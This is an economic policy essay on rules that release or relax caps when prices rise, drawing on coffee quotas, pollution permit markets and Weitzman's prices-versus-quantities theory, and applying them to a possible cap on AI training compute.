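Importers also couldn't get the kinds of coffee they wanted. American sales of gourmet coffee more than tripled between 1983 and 1989, to an estimated $675 million. Each country's quota was fixed and its climate determined what it could grow, so the supply of the better beans couldn't rise to match demand.

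The trigger variable was also badly suited to detecting this kind of shortage. Suppose Other Milds rose to $1.70 while Robusta fell to $1.06. The indicator would be $1.38, inside the target band, so the quota would not change even though buyers were short of Other Milds and oversupplied with Robusta. Earlier agreements had adjusted quotas by type of coffee, but from 1980 the members relied on one combined price.

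*The International Coffee Agreement*, a university thesis of the late 1980s, treated the system as a cartel and found its structure sound, but noted that no rule could prevent a country from withdrawing its support. A release trigger governs what happens while members still want the agreement, and by 1989 the United States, the largest buyer, no longer did. It left the International Coffee Organization in 1993.

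### Whether the quotas steadied prices

Assessments of the agreement depend on the period they cover. Pieterse and Silvis looked at 1980 to 1986 and concluded that the agreement had achieved its goal, since the price had stayed in or near the target band except for a short spell in 1984. Foli, writing after the collapse, concluded that none of the four agreements had stabilised prices for long. Both conclusions can be right, because a long slump followed six fairly steady years.

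Neither assessment shows what prices would have been without quotas. Prices were also stable from 1972 to 1975, when there were no quotas. The two Brazilian crop failures offer a rough comparison. After the frost of 1975, the price rose more than fivefold. After the drought of 1985, which followed five years of quotas, it peaked somewhere above $2. Quotas had encouraged producers to store surplus coffee, which they could sell when the crop failed. But the frost destroyed half of Brazil's coffee trees, while the drought mainly ruined one harvest, so the quotas explain at most part of the difference.

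The price slump after 1989 suggests that quotas had been holding the price up. World production was heading for a record of more than 100 million bags in 1987–88, and much of that coffee would have reached the market sooner without quotas. Some of the price fall in July 1989 was therefore a delayed effect of surpluses built up under the agreement.

Higher prices benefited some producers more than others, because the system favoured countries that had exported a lot in the past, above all Brazil. Indonesia's output had been growing, and in 1984–85 it sold about 2.6 million bags, more than two-fifths of its crop, outside the agreement, often at a steep discount.

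Importers complained that the rule relied on an indicator price in dollars. That price rose by only 8% between late 1980 and late 1984, but the dollar gained so much value over the same period that the price in French francs more than doubled. European countries asked for a lower target band, and when the dollar later fell, producers asked for a higher one.

### Sugar and tin

Two other commodity agreements failed in the mid-1980s, neither because of a release rule. The International Sugar Agreement of 1977 also used export quotas, which its members did not renew in 1984 because, according to Pieterse and Silvis, the agreement covered too little of the world market. The European Community, one of the largest exporters, had not joined. If half the sellers accept a limit and the rest expand, the limit mostly shifts sales to those who expand, and even a well-drafted trigger cannot prevent that.

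The International Tin Agreement relied mainly on a buffer stock, a store of metal that a manager adds to when the price is low and sells from when it is high. Such a scheme can run out of money. Tin prices stayed weak, and the manager kept buying until October 1985, when he could no longer pay. Trading in tin on the London Metal Exchange stopped. A coffee quota needed no buying fund because it limited what exporting countries could sell, and lifting it cost the International Coffee Organization nothing.

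The collapse of the tin agreement also affected coffee. Pieterse and Silvis think it made governments less willing to intervene in commodity markets, just as members of the coffee agreement were arguing about how to bring their quotas back.

### Why a high price was a good reason to release the quotas

The 1983 agreement aimed for "adequate supplies of coffee at fair prices to consumers" and a decent return for producers. Its quotas protected producers against a glut. Limiting exports made sense at 90 cents a pound, when there was too much coffee on the market. At $2 there was a shortage, and a quota would have made it worse for buyers while protecting producers from a glut that no longer existed.

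The price therefore measured both how much the quota was needed and how much it cost. When the price rose, the need fell and the cost grew, so members never had to choose between the quota's purpose and relief from it.

Suspending the quotas also tended to lower the high price that had triggered the suspension, because exports rose. The fall in price was then supposed to bring the quotas back. If the trigger had fired too early, growers would have lost some income until the members restored the limit. That loss could be serious for Uganda, which earned 94% of its export revenue from coffee in 1985, but a later quota could partly recover it.

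Producers also stood to gain from suspending the quotas. Exporters with coffee in the warehouse could then sell it at $2, so they pressed for release before the rule required it.

After the treaty quotas ended, coffee producers again lifted a limit when coffee was scarce and tried to restore it when the price fell, this time without the consuming countries. In October 1993 a group of producing countries began withholding part of their exports to raise the price. They dropped the scheme early in 1994, when prices passed its targets, and announced in December that they would start again because prices were falling, according to Inter Press Service's *Return of Retention Scheme Jolts Market* (1994). The news agency attributed most of that year's price rise to two frosts and a drought in Brazil, so the scheme may have done little to raise prices.

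## What happened when pollution caps were given price ceilings and reserves?

The coffee quotas lapsed when coffee became expensive, whereas release rules in pollution markets depend on the price of a permit to pollute. A high permit price means that obeying the cap has become expensive, but the pollution does as much harm as before. Permit prices have risen above the level set in the rules in southern California, the eastern United States and New Zealand, but apparently never in the European Union's main carbon market.

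### How a permit market works

A pollution cap limits how many tonnes of a pollutant a group of factories may emit each year. The regulator issues that many permits, free or by auction, and a factory must hand in one for each tonne it emits. Factories can trade permits, so a factory that can cut a tonne for $20 will do so and sell its spare permit to one that would have to spend $90. The permit price settles at roughly the cost of the most expensive cut needed to keep the whole group under the cap.

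Suppose the cap is 100 tonnes. The factories would emit 160 tonnes if permits cost nothing, and they cut one tonne for each dollar added to the permit price. The price is then $60. In a year of heavy demand, they would emit 190 tonnes if permits cost nothing, so the price has to reach $90 to keep emissions at 100 tonnes.

With a price ceiling of $70, the regulator sells as many additional permits as anyone wants at that price, so the price never goes higher and the factories emit 120 tonnes. An allowance reserve limits the number of additional permits, so it works like a ceiling in a small shortage but runs out in a large one. If the regulator has only 10 permits to sell at $70, buyers take them all, emissions reach 110 tonnes and the price rises to $80. In a milder year, with demand of 175 tonnes, buyers would need only five of the ten and the price would stay at $70.

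### Extra, borrowed and compensated permits

Releasing 10 permits does not always add 10 tonnes of pollution. Suppose the cap is 100 tonnes a year for three years, and the regulator releases 10 permits in year 2.

| Type of permit | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Cuts elsewhere | Three-year total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra | 100 | 110 | 100 | 0 | 310 |
| Borrowed from year 3 | 100 | 110 | 90 | 0 | 300 |
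| Compensated by cuts outside the market | 100 | 110 | 100 | 10 | 300 |

Borrowing keeps the total at 300 only if the regulator collects the debt. With 90 permits on sale in year 3, the price will probably be high again, and factories will ask to borrow from year 4. Carbon dioxide stays in the air so long that a tonne emitted this year does about as much harm as one emitted next year. But timing can matter for pollution such as smog, because cleaner air next summer does nothing for people who breathed dirty air this summer.

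Compensation works only if the outside cuts are real and would not have happened anyway. If four of the ten tonnes would have disappeared without the scheme, the true total is 304. In *An Evaluation of the South Coast Air Quality Management District's Regional Clean Air Incentives Market* (2002), the US Environmental Protection Agency warned that regulators must measure outside cuts about as accurately as emissions inside the market. That is hard to do for cars. The location of the cuts matters too. Environmental groups objected that scrapping old vehicles across a region does little for poor neighbourhoods next to a refinery that keeps polluting.

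### Southern California in 2000 and 2001

RECLAIM, the market that EPA was evaluating, started in 1994. It capped emissions of nitrogen oxides, which help form smog, from about 350 power plants, refineries and factories around Los Angeles. The cap was due to fall from 105 tons a day to 27 by 2003.

The regional regulator, South Coast AQMD, set no price ceiling and kept no reserve. Its rules required a review if the average permit price passed $15,000 a ton. AQMD's executive officer then had six months to send an evaluation to the state and federal regulators, and had to propose rule changes to deal with any specific problem. Those changes could go to a vote, but passing the price level did not release any permits.

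For several years, hardly any facilities needed more permits. EPA found that in the first two years AQMD had issued permits for 40 to 60% more pollution than the facilities emitted. Permits for 1994 sold for $26 a ton and permits for 1998 for $451, so companies bought permits instead of pollution controls. By May 1998, they were investing in controls at about 20% of the rate AQMD had projected. AQMD's own audit reported the problem, but EPA's team could not find any corrective action. A trigger based on how much control equipment companies installed would have given about two years' more warning than one based on permit prices.

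The shortage came in the summer of 2000, after California had deregulated its electricity market. Drought in the Northwest had reduced hydropower, and old boilers around Los Angeles ran far more than their owners had planned. Power plants had received about 14% of that year's permits. According to South Coast AQMD's *Report on Potential Backstop Measures to Stabilize NOx RECLAIM Trading Credits Prices* (2001), they bought 67% of the sold permits that expired in December. They could afford to because the electricity market paid every generator the price of the highest accepted bid, and customers ultimately paid for the permits. Some economists have since argued that certain generators deliberately overpaid, because an expensive permit justified a higher bid for their electricity.

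In 1999, permits for 2000 sold for an average of $4,284 a ton. During 2000, the average was about $39,000 by one South Coast AQMD figure and over $45,000 by another. Prices peaked in February 2001 at $62 a pound, or $124,000 a ton, according to the agency's *Progress Report on Installation of NOx Control Equipment at RECLAIM Facilities* (2003).

AQMD's staff listed many possible remedies, including emergency price caps and two more years to make the remaining cuts. They recommended separating the large power plants from the market, and the board did so in May 2001, almost a year after prices began rising sharply. The plants had to install controls and pay $7.50 into a mitigation fund for each pound they emitted beyond what their permits allowed. That is $15,000 a ton, the same as the old review level, so AQMD had in effect created a price ceiling for one industry during the emergency.

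Permits for 2001 cost an average of $28 a pound in the spring of that year, $22 in the summer and $11 by the last quarter. In early 2003, permits for 2002 averaged less than $1 a pound. AQMD credited its amendments for the drop, but over the same months the electricity crisis was easing and companies were finally buying pollution controls. From January 2001 to June 2003, 39 facilities filed 107 applications to install controls, which AQMD expected to remove more than 2,800 tons a year. Facilities filed the most applications in the first quarter of 2001, before the amendments, when prices were highest.

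That timing supports the companies and brokers who told EPA that high prices would have solved the problem without intervention, but it isn't conclusive, because AQMD had announced in January that it wanted compliance plans from the larger facilities. The same critics complained that sudden rule changes made planning difficult. Power plants had also been told to leave the market, and once the permit price fell below $7.50, they paid more for their excess emissions than they would have paid there.

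EPA's research team thought AQMD should have had a plan ready, such as a fee of $8 a pound announced in advance. A company could then compare the cost of new equipment with the fee and would have no reason to hope for cheaper relief.

New permits from outside the market added little to the supply. In 2000, emission cuts by vehicles and other small sources produced permits for 218 tons, while power plants bought permits for 4,450 tons. EPA reported in late 2002 that few further projects to make such cuts had gone ahead.

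Emissions fell by 19% between 1994 and 2000, compared with the 65% AQMD had projected. EPA mainly blamed the generous initial allocations. The 2001 release came too late to have caused the shortfall.

The review level is still $15,000 a ton, and prices have been above it since 2021. The board reviewed this in 2022 and decided to change nothing. In February 2026 the staff recommended no further action, according to South Coast AQMD's *Hybrid Stationary Source Committee Meeting* (2026), although permits for 2026 had sold for an average of $37,000 a ton in 2025. Facilities emitted 4,258 tons in the 2024 compliance year and had permits for 5,292. An automatic release at $15,000 would have added permits to a market where about 20% were already going unused. AQMD is working to move the remaining facilities out of RECLAIM and back to conventional rules.

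### The Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative

The Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative (RGGI) is a group of eastern US states that cap carbon dioxide from power plants and sell most of the permits at quarterly auctions. Each year the states set aside a reserve of permits, which they sell if the auction price would otherwise exceed a trigger price. The trigger price was $17.03 in 2025 and rises 7% a year, according to IETA (2025), a trade association for carbon markets.

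Buyers took the whole 2025 reserve at the year's first auction, in March. None was left for the other three auctions, according to Potomac Economics' *Secondary Market Report* (2025). Permits sold for $19.63 in June and $22.25 in September, according to RGGI's *News and Releases*. The March release may have kept prices lower than they would otherwise have been, but it didn't hold them near the trigger.

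The next reserve permits were due in March 2026 at $18.22, about $4 below the September price. When the trigger price is that far below the market price, buyers can expect the reserve to sell out at the first opportunity, and it becomes a routine addition to supply.

The states announced new rules in July 2025, to begin in 2027. The cap that year will be about 69.8 million tons, down from 75.7 million under the old rules, according to ICAP, an international forum of governments with carbon markets. The reserve will have two tiers of about 11.75 million permits each, according to RGGI. ICAP puts the old reserve at 10 million. Resources' *Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative Will See Improvements* reports that the tiers will open at $19.50 and $29.25, and that no permit will sell for less than $9.

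These permits are extra, so the amount of pollution the states allow depends on the price.

| Permits for 2027, in millions | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Cap alone | 75.7 | 69.8 |
| Cap and first tier | 85.7 | 81.6 |
| Cap and both tiers | No second tier | 93.3 |

The new rules are stricter at any price below $29.25. If the price is high enough to empty both tiers of the reserve, they allow 7.6 million tons more than the old rules. The reserve has grown to about a third of the cap, so the 2027 cap is 69.8 million tons only while permits stay cheap.

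### New Zealand's reserve

New Zealand began auctioning carbon permits in March 2021, with a reserve of 7 million permits for the year and a trigger price of NZ$50. In July, the Ministry for the Environment (2021) warned that the auction settings relied on out-of-date figures for emissions and the cost of cutting them. It thought high bids would probably release the reserve in 2022 unless the government raised the trigger price.

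The price first passed the trigger at the auction of 1 September 2021, which cleared at $53.85, according to Carbon News' *NZU price crashes through CCR* (2021). A law firm's note, *Emissions Trading Scheme auctions and how they work* (2021), reports that all 7 million reserve permits sold that day.

The government then raised the 2022 trigger from $51 to $70, the level its independent adviser, the Climate Change Commission, had recommended. It kept the reserve at 7 million, as the Ministry for the Environment's *Release of updates to NZ ETS regulations and SGG levy* shows. Farmers Weekly reported that buyers had emptied the 2022 reserve by the June auction, which cleared at $76, with two auctions still to come.

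In July the Commission proposed fewer permits and a much higher trigger price. The market price jumped from about $72.50 to more than $82 within a day, although the supply of permits had not changed and the government had not yet accepted the advice. Traders evidently valued a permit partly by the price at which the government might sell more, so a higher trigger can raise the market price well before that price reaches the trigger.

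The Commission also wanted two tiers instead of one, both with triggers far above the existing level, as Anderson Lloyd's *Climate Change Commission releases advice on Emissions Trading Scheme unit limits* explains. The Commission repeated the recommendation the following year. In a later round, it advised adjusting the price settings only for inflation because the market needed confidence, according to BusinessDesk's *Climate Commission's 'steady as you go' advice on ETS price controls*.

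Each permit covers one tonne, so the two releases allowed up to 14 million tonnes of emissions beyond what the ordinary auctions would have. The effect on actual emissions is harder to establish because companies in New Zealand stockpile permits, and a permit bought in 2021 could cover a tonne emitted years later. The Commission's method for setting auction volumes starts from national emissions budgets, so the government could also recover the 14 million by auctioning fewer permits in later years, though it would have no deadline for doing so.

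### The European Union's rule

The EU's rule for its main carbon market compares the average permit price over six months with the average over the preceding two years. If the recent average is more than 2.4 times the earlier one, 75 million permits go on the market, under the 2023 wording in Better Regulation's *Article 29a Measures in the event of excessive price fluctuations* (2023). The trigger price therefore varies with past prices. With a two-year average of €70, the six-month average would have to exceed €168.

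Before the 2023 amendment made releases automatic, Article 29a left much more to officials. If the price stayed above three times the two-year average for more than six months, the European Commission only had to call a committee meeting. If the price rise didn't reflect changes in the market's fundamentals, the EU could then choose to act, for instance by holding some auctions early.

Because the test is relative, it detects a sudden rise much better than a steady one. A price that doubled steadily every year would be eight times as high after three years but would never meet the test, since its six-month average would always be about 2.2 times the average for the previous two years. But a recovery from two years at €20 to six months at €50 would release 75 million permits, even if companies had paid €50 without trouble before the slump. A relative test never goes out of date as New Zealand's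 $50 did, but it doesn't protect companies against a price that is high but hasn't risen suddenly.

The old rules allowed early auctions, which borrowed permits from later ones, while the 75 million permits under the new rules would come from a reserve. The EU first stocked that reserve with 900 million permits withheld from auctions between 2014 and 2016, according to Chatham Partners' *Amendments to Decision (EU) 2015/1814*. Releasing the 75 million wouldn't exceed what the EU once planned to issue, but it would raise total emissions if those permits would otherwise have expired in the reserve.

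Whether reserve permits expire has become a practical question in the EU's second carbon market, which will cover fuels for buildings and road transport. The market's rule releases 50 million permits if the average price stays above twice that of the preceding six months for more than three months. In 2027 and 2028, the threshold is 1.5 times. A separate trigger is set at €45. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed bigger and earlier releases, S&P Global reported. It also proposed that the 600 million permits in the reserve stay valid after 2030. Permits that would have expired could then be used, so the change could raise total emissions without the EU creating any new permits.

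### Did the release rules keep these caps alive?

Supporters of release rules argue that governments abandon caps that become too expensive, so a cap that loosens and survives cuts more pollution than a strict one that lasts three years. Critics reply that companies and governments come to treat the extra permits as part of the normal supply, and the cap no longer limits pollution.

Of the markets covered here, RECLAIM comes closest to having no release rule. Its board rewrote the rules within a year of the price spike, so the lack of a release rule did not keep the cap strict. The market still survived. Most facilities stayed in it, and in June 2003 the board asked staff to prepare for the power plants' return at the start of 2004. An agreed release rule might have spared companies a year of uncertainty, but this case doesn't suggest that the programme needed one to survive.

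RGGI offers mixed evidence that a reserve helps states accept a cap. According to ICAP, Virginia stopped taking part in December 2023 and Pennsylvania formally ended its participation in November 2025, although both could have relied on the reserve. A new governor of Virginia signed a law to rejoin in February 2026, so the reserve evidently mattered less to Virginia than who was in office. The evidence looks stronger for the ten states that negotiated the 2027 rules, because they adopted a lower cap and a larger reserve in the same package. This is consistent with a bargain between cautious and ambitious states, though it doesn't prove that the cautious ones would have refused the lower cap on its own.

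The best evidence that governments want a release rule comes from the EU. During the negotiations over the 2023 amendments, the Czech Republic proposed automatically releasing 50 million permits in the main market too, after only three months of high prices. In the second market, the European Commission offered its larger releases before any company had needed a permit. The Commission said that more permits could reach the market in a year than the 60 million the cap has to shrink by annually. Critics fear that a release on that scale could cancel more than a year's planned cuts.

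New Zealand's experience suggests the opposite. After its reserve sold out in 2021, the government raised the trigger price for the next release, and its adviser asked for even higher triggers. A release can draw attention to a badly chosen trigger price and lead to a stricter rule, at least where an independent body reviews the settings every year.

Neither side gives enough weight to how many permits a market starts with. Regulators admitted to EPA that they had over-allocated RECLAIM's permits to make the market politically feasible. The extra permits weakened the cap from the start, regardless of price, and EPA considered them the main reason for the shortfall in emission cuts. A release rule that let AQMD start with a tighter cap could have produced cleaner air, even if it had released some permits in 2000.

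## Why does a safety cap differ from a commercial one?

Coffee quotas were meant to hold the price up, so growers could do without them when coffee was expensive. A safety cap exists to prevent harm, and a high permit price doesn't reduce that harm.

Suppose a theatre has a fire limit of 500 people, and tickets to a hit show resell for as much as $400. That price reflects how many more people want to get in, not how quickly 600 people could leave through the same exits. A rule that raised the limit whenever tickets passed $300 would overfill the hall on the most popular nights. If the owners had set the limit only to keep tickets expensive, the same rule would do no harm and would please the public.

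People setting a safety cap still have to weigh the added safety against what it restricts. Limiting a theatre to 50 people would be safer than limiting it to 500, but nobody proposes that because the extra safety isn't worth closing most of the theatre. It is harder to decide how far a safety cap should give way when obeying it unexpectedly becomes more burdensome.

### Weitzman's comparison of prices and limits

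The standard theory comes from the economist Martin Weitzman's 1974 article *Prices vs. Quantities*. Suppose a regulator wants factories to clean up a river. It can order a fixed amount of clean-up, or it can charge a fee for each unit of pollution, in which case the factories clean up until removing the next unit would cost them more than the fee. If the regulator knew the factories' costs, it could get the same result either way, but it has to choose before it knows them. An order makes the amount of clean-up certain and leaves the cost uncertain, while a fee does the reverse.

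A price ceiling makes a cap behave like a fee once the permit price reaches the ceiling, so the comparison applies to release triggers that watch a price. Weitzman's formula for the advantage of the fee over the order is:

advantage = (variance of cost shocks / 2c²) × (c − b)

Here c is the slope of marginal cost, meaning how much more each extra unit of clean-up costs than the last. b is the slope of marginal benefit, meaning how much less each extra unit is worth to the public than the last. The variance measures how far costs are likely to differ from the regulator's estimate.

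Suppose the regulator expects the last unit of clean-up needed to meet its target to cost $10 and be worth $10, so it considers a fee of $10. Marginal cost then turns out to be $2 higher or lower than expected, with equal probability, so its variance is 4. Each further unit costs $2 more than the last, so c is 2. With the fee, the factories stop one unit short of the target if costs are high and go one unit past it if costs are low.

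| Outcome with a $10 fee | Factories | Public, if b = 1 | Public, if b = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costs high, one unit less | Save $11 | Loses $10.50 | Loses $15 |
| Costs low, one unit more | Spend $9 | Gains $9.50 | Gains $5 |
| Net effect in either case | | +$0.50 | −$4 |

The formula gives the same answers. Its first part is 4 divided by 8, or 0.5. Multiplying that by 2 − 1 gives +0.5, and multiplying it by 2 − 10 gives −4.

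When b is 1, each unit of clean-up is worth nearly as much as the next, so it makes sense to do less when clean-up is expensive and more when it is cheap. When b is 10, the unit that factories skip in an expensive year is worth far more than they save, and the extra unit they do in a cheap year is worth much less than it costs. Weitzman's examples of steep benefits include the pollution level that makes a river just unfit for swimming and the level of defence that just neutralises an opponent's offence. The regulator should fix the quantity near such a point.

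A price rule can also go badly wrong when marginal cost is nearly flat. If c were 0.5 instead of 2, the same $2 surprise would change clean-up by four units instead of one, and even with b at 1 the fee would be $4 worse than the order. An AI cap could have this problem if a few wealthy developers valued extra training runs at about the same amount. The regulator would sell no extra permits at a price ceiling just above that amount, but might sell dozens at one just below it. This is why Weitzman thought planners would often prefer quantities, which are better at avoiding very bad mistakes.

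A fee works better than rigid individual quotas when many producers have costs that vary independently, because those with the lowest costs then do most of the clean-up. A cap with tradable permits has the same effect, so this is not an argument against caps in general. The advantage would also be smaller in AI, because developers buy similar chips and use similar methods, so their costs probably rise and fall together.

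All of this assumes that the regulator cannot quickly change its choice. Weitzman notes that the distinction would not matter if planners could adjust their orders continually and producers responded at once. The case for a price trigger therefore depends on how slowly the regulator acts, and a body that could reset an AI cap every week would have little use for one.

### Caps with a price ceiling

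A permit market with a price ceiling combines a cap with a tax. Roberts and Spence were among the first to suggest it, in *Effluent charges and licenses under uncertainty* (1976). The economist William Pizer explains in *Prices vs. Quantities Revisited* (1997) that a scheme with a very high ceiling is an ordinary cap, because nobody buys extra permits at that price. If the government issues very few permits, everyone buys extra ones and the scheme works like a tax. The best version of the combined scheme therefore does at least as well as the best cap or the best tax.

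Pizer tested these policies on climate change, using a model of the world economy that allowed for a wide range of growth rates, costs and damages. The best carbon tax produced expected net benefits of $337 billion, against $69 billion for the best fixed cap. The best hybrid did only slightly better than the tax. The hybrid was more useful when the government had chosen a poor target. Holding emissions to their 1990 level with a price ceiling of $100 per ton of carbon did much better than the same target without one, because the ceiling limited the cost if the economy grew quickly.

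The tax did so well because b is almost zero for carbon dioxide. The gas accumulates, and a year's emissions add little to the stock already in the air. Pizer puts that stock at 760 billion tons of carbon in 1995 and annual emissions at about 10 billion. Even a year with no emissions would barely change the damage that one more ton does. For 2010, he estimated b at 0.0012 and c at 5.4, with a variance of 270, which gives the tax an advantage of about $25 billion under Weitzman's formula.

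The formula leaves out a good deal. That $25 billion becomes $10 billion when discounted to 1995. But when Pizer simulated the same year in full, the tax was worth about $2.5 billion and the permits $0.3 billion. The tax was still much better, but its advantage was roughly a fifth of what the formula suggested.

Pizer names several conditions that would weaken his result. Clean technology might flatten the cost curve once it is in use. A cut in one year might lead to cuts in later years, since a company that builds a cleaner plant keeps it for decades, and the effect on the total stock of gas would then be much larger. He also assumes that damage increases smoothly with the amount of gas in the air. His result can't simply be applied to a hazard that doesn't fit these assumptions, and the damage from a dangerous AI system might not increase smoothly.

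### Harm that begins at an unknown level

Some harms start suddenly when a threshold is crossed. *Climate Change Catastrophes* (Pizer, 2003) explains why such harms seem to favour a strict limit. Staying below the threshold brings a huge benefit, while small changes well above or below it make little difference. In Weitzman's terms, b is enormous at the threshold and close to zero elsewhere.

That reasoning is strongest when the regulator knows where the threshold is. Suppose each permit covers a fixed amount of compute, and the regulator knows that a catastrophe costing $100 billion will follow if companies use more than 150 permits. It should then issue 150 permits and never release another at any plausible price.

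If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 100 and 200 permits, each permit after the hundredth adds a 1% chance of catastrophe, or $1 billion of expected harm. The expected benefit of withholding a permit is therefore the same across that range, as it is for carbon. Pizer noted in a 1997 paper that uncertainty about a threshold tends to smooth the expected damage. On these assumptions, Weitzman's formula favours a price.

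So an unknown threshold doesn't by itself justify a strict cap, but it does determine how high the price ceiling has to be. In this example, the ceiling should be $1 billion a permit, because that is the expected harm. If it were set at $50 million because developers could afford that, companies would buy permits that did far more expected harm than the companies gained. New Zealand's carbon market based its settings partly on the cost of cutting emissions, which is a natural approach when the aim is to protect companies from high prices. The ceiling for a safety cap has to be based on an estimate of the harm.

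If the catastrophe cost $100 trillion, the ceiling would be $1 trillion, and the cap would in practice have no release. Anyone who thinks AI could cause human extinction will probably object to putting a price on it at all. Even for smaller harms, estimates could easily differ by a factor of a hundred, so the choice of ceiling would almost entirely determine how the cap works.

The flat result also depends on the threshold being equally likely to fall at every level. If experts thought it was probably close to 150, the permits around that number would account for most of the risk, and b would be steep there, which would again favor a fixed limit.

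### When cost and danger rise together

Weitzman's formula treats surprises about cost as independent of surprises about harm, in which case uncertainty about harm does not affect the choice between a price and a limit. In a footnote, Weitzman corrects the formula for cases where the two are linked by subtracting their covariance divided by c. The covariance is positive when cost and harm tend to rise together and negative when they tend to move in opposite directions.

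In the river example, suppose that whenever clean-up costs $2 more than expected, each unit of clean-up is also worth $2 more. The covariance is 4, so the correction is 4 divided by 2, or $2. With b at 1, subtracting this turns the fee's $0.50 advantage into a $1.50 disadvantage. When costs are high, the factories still save $11 by skipping a unit, but the public now loses $12.50 instead of $10.50.

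| When obeying the limit becomes more expensive | Covariance | Advantage of the price rule, b = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| The limit becomes less necessary | −4 | +$2.50 |
| The need for the limit doesn't change | 0 | +$0.50 |
| The limit becomes more necessary | +4 | −$1.50 |

Coffee belongs in the top row. Carbon dioxide is close to the middle row, at least for short-lived shocks such as a cold winter that raises demand for fuel. A cap on training compute could well belong in the bottom row.

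The link does not have to be strong to eliminate the price rule's advantage. In this example, the advantage disappears at a covariance of 1, meaning that the value of restraint rises by 50 cents when its cost rises by $2.

Many economists overlooked the footnote for years. Stavins (1996), in *Correlated Uncertainty and Policy Instrument Choice*, observed that environmental economists had treated uncertainty about benefits as irrelevant for two decades. He found that, with plausible values, a positive correlation between uncertain benefits and costs could change the usual recommendation from a price to a quantity limit. A change from a quantity limit to a price seemed less likely.

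Even for carbon, technology can link the cost of cutting emissions to the harm they cause. A cheap new source of clean power lowers that cost today. It also lowers future emissions, so a ton emitted now will do slightly less harm because it adds to a smaller stock of carbon in the atmosphere.

The link between demand and danger could be more direct in AI. Demand for compute may rise because models have become more capable, and more capable models may also be more dangerous. In the earlier example, there were 100 permits and the threshold was somewhere between 100 and 200. If a new training method halved the compute needed to produce the same system, the threshold would fall to between 50 and 100, and the existing cap would no longer keep companies below it. The regulator should then cut the number of permits to 50, but a price trigger would increase it.

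In Weitzman's analysis, the ideal cap would respond to surprises in both the cost and the value of clean-up. With b at 1 and costs up by $2, the clean-up target should fall by two-thirds of a unit if the value of clean-up hasn't changed, stay the same if the value has also risen by $2, and rise by two-thirds of a unit if the value has risen by $4. Weitzman thought full instructions of this kind were impractical, partly because often only the producer knows the true costs. A price trigger is a simplified version that responds to cost but not to harm.

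A confirmation window made sense for coffee, but in a compute cap it could make this problem worse, because it would tend to block the safer releases and allow the more dangerous ones. The window allows a release only if the price stays high. A brief rise in the price of compute permits might come from one company rushing to meet a deadline, and releasing a few more permits would do little harm. A rise caused by a better training method would last, because the method stays known once someone has found it, so the release would go ahead.

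A lasting rise in demand isn't always a sign of danger. Electricity might become cheaper, or investors more optimistic, with little change in what the models can do. A method that made models more reliable could raise demand and reduce the risk, which would put compute in the top row of the table. The strength and even the sign of the correlation between demand and risk have to be measured. According to the theory, a modest positive correlation can be enough to make a price trigger harmful, so anyone proposing one for a safety cap needs evidence that the correlation is weak or negative.

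Combining a cap with a price ceiling doesn't avoid the problem of correlated uncertainty. *A Note on Correlated Uncertainty and Hybrid Environmental Policies* (Stranlund, 2015) shows that this uncertainty changes both the best design of such hybrids and how well they work. A simple tax is normally the best policy if each unit of pollution does the same harm, but Stranlund finds that with correlated uncertainty, this condition is neither necessary nor sufficient for a tax to be best. The flat expected harm from an unknown threshold is therefore not enough to justify a price rule for AI.

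### The danger that a strict cap won't last

The main argument for release rules in pollution markets is that a cap nobody can afford won't last, and this applies to safety caps too. Pizer expected that if a climate target turned out to be extremely expensive, the parties would "in all likelihood" agree to relax it, as RECLAIM's board relaxed its rules in 2001. If a cap won't be kept in full anyway, a small release under agreed rules may be better than repeal.

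Whether a stepped release is better than no release rule depends on the kind of harm. Suppose companies would use 300 units of compute a year without a cap, and a cap limits them to 100 for ten years. In year 4 the cap becomes very expensive. A stepped release would let use rise to 120 for that year only. Without a release rule, legislators might repeal the cap in year 4, and use would then stay at 300 through year 10.

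A strict cap allows 1,000 units in total if it survives and 2,400 if legislators repeal it. The stepped release allows 1,020. The table gives the chance of repeal above which each release rule, a stepped release or a one-year suspension of the whole cap, would do less expected harm than a strict cap.

| Kind of harm | Stepped release to 120 | Full suspension for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional to total use | 1.4% | 14% |
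| One catastrophe, at an unknown level between 100 and 200 units a year | 20% | Never |
| One catastrophe, at any level above 110 units a year | Never | Never |

Even a small chance of repeal justifies a stepped release when harm accumulates, as it does with climate change. But the strict cap is better when the danger is a catastrophe with an unknown threshold, unless repeal is fairly likely. Full suspension never helps against such a catastrophe, because one year at 300 units is certain to cross the threshold.

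These figures assume that the release removes all pressure for repeal. If it only halved the chance of repeal, the 20% in the table would rise to about 33%. The release might also lead legislators to repeal the cap, if companies that had once bought extra permits came to rely on them.

A very high permit price gives companies a reason to evade the cap by training models in secret or in countries outside the agreement, where nobody checks what they are doing. Releasing more permits would probably make the world safer if 20 units of open, monitored training replaced 20 units of hidden training. But that replacement may not happen, because a company that already has a secret data center could take the new permits and keep the data center running.

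It is also hard to tell when a cap has become too expensive to keep. Pizer warned that companies could make their costs look high if they saw a prospect of the cap being relaxed. AI developers would be well placed to do this, because they know much better than any government what another training run is worth to them. A regulator should probably give more weight to signs that are expensive to fake, such as companies closing projects, than to forecasts of what the cap will cost them.

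### Truck drivers' hours in an emergency

US limits on truck drivers' hours are a safety cap with an automatic release. Tired drivers crash more often, so a driver carrying freight may normally drive for at most 11 hours within a 14-hour period, after 10 hours in a row off duty. A driver also must stop driving after 60 hours on duty in seven days, or 70 in eight if the company operates every day of the week.

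Section 390.23 of title 49 of the Code of Federal Regulations lifts these limits when the president, a governor or the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), which regulates trucking safety, declares an emergency. Nobody has to approve individual drivers or trips. The release covers only drivers who are giving direct assistance in the emergency, such as taking fuel to a town after a hurricane. Drivers have to take the required rest before they go back to ordinary freight, where the normal limits apply again. Even during the emergency, a driver who asks for rest must get it.

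The trigger is a disruption to people's lives, not the cost of obeying the rule. A driver is just as tired after 13 hours at the wheel during a hurricane, and the roads may be worse, but the delivery is more valuable. A hospital that is running out of fuel for its generators may lose patients if the truck stops for ten hours. Weitzman gives a similar example of a rescue operation that needs a certain number of flights, where too few would mean disaster. In a trucking emergency, getting the supplies through has the steep benefit, which can outweigh the benefit of limiting hours.

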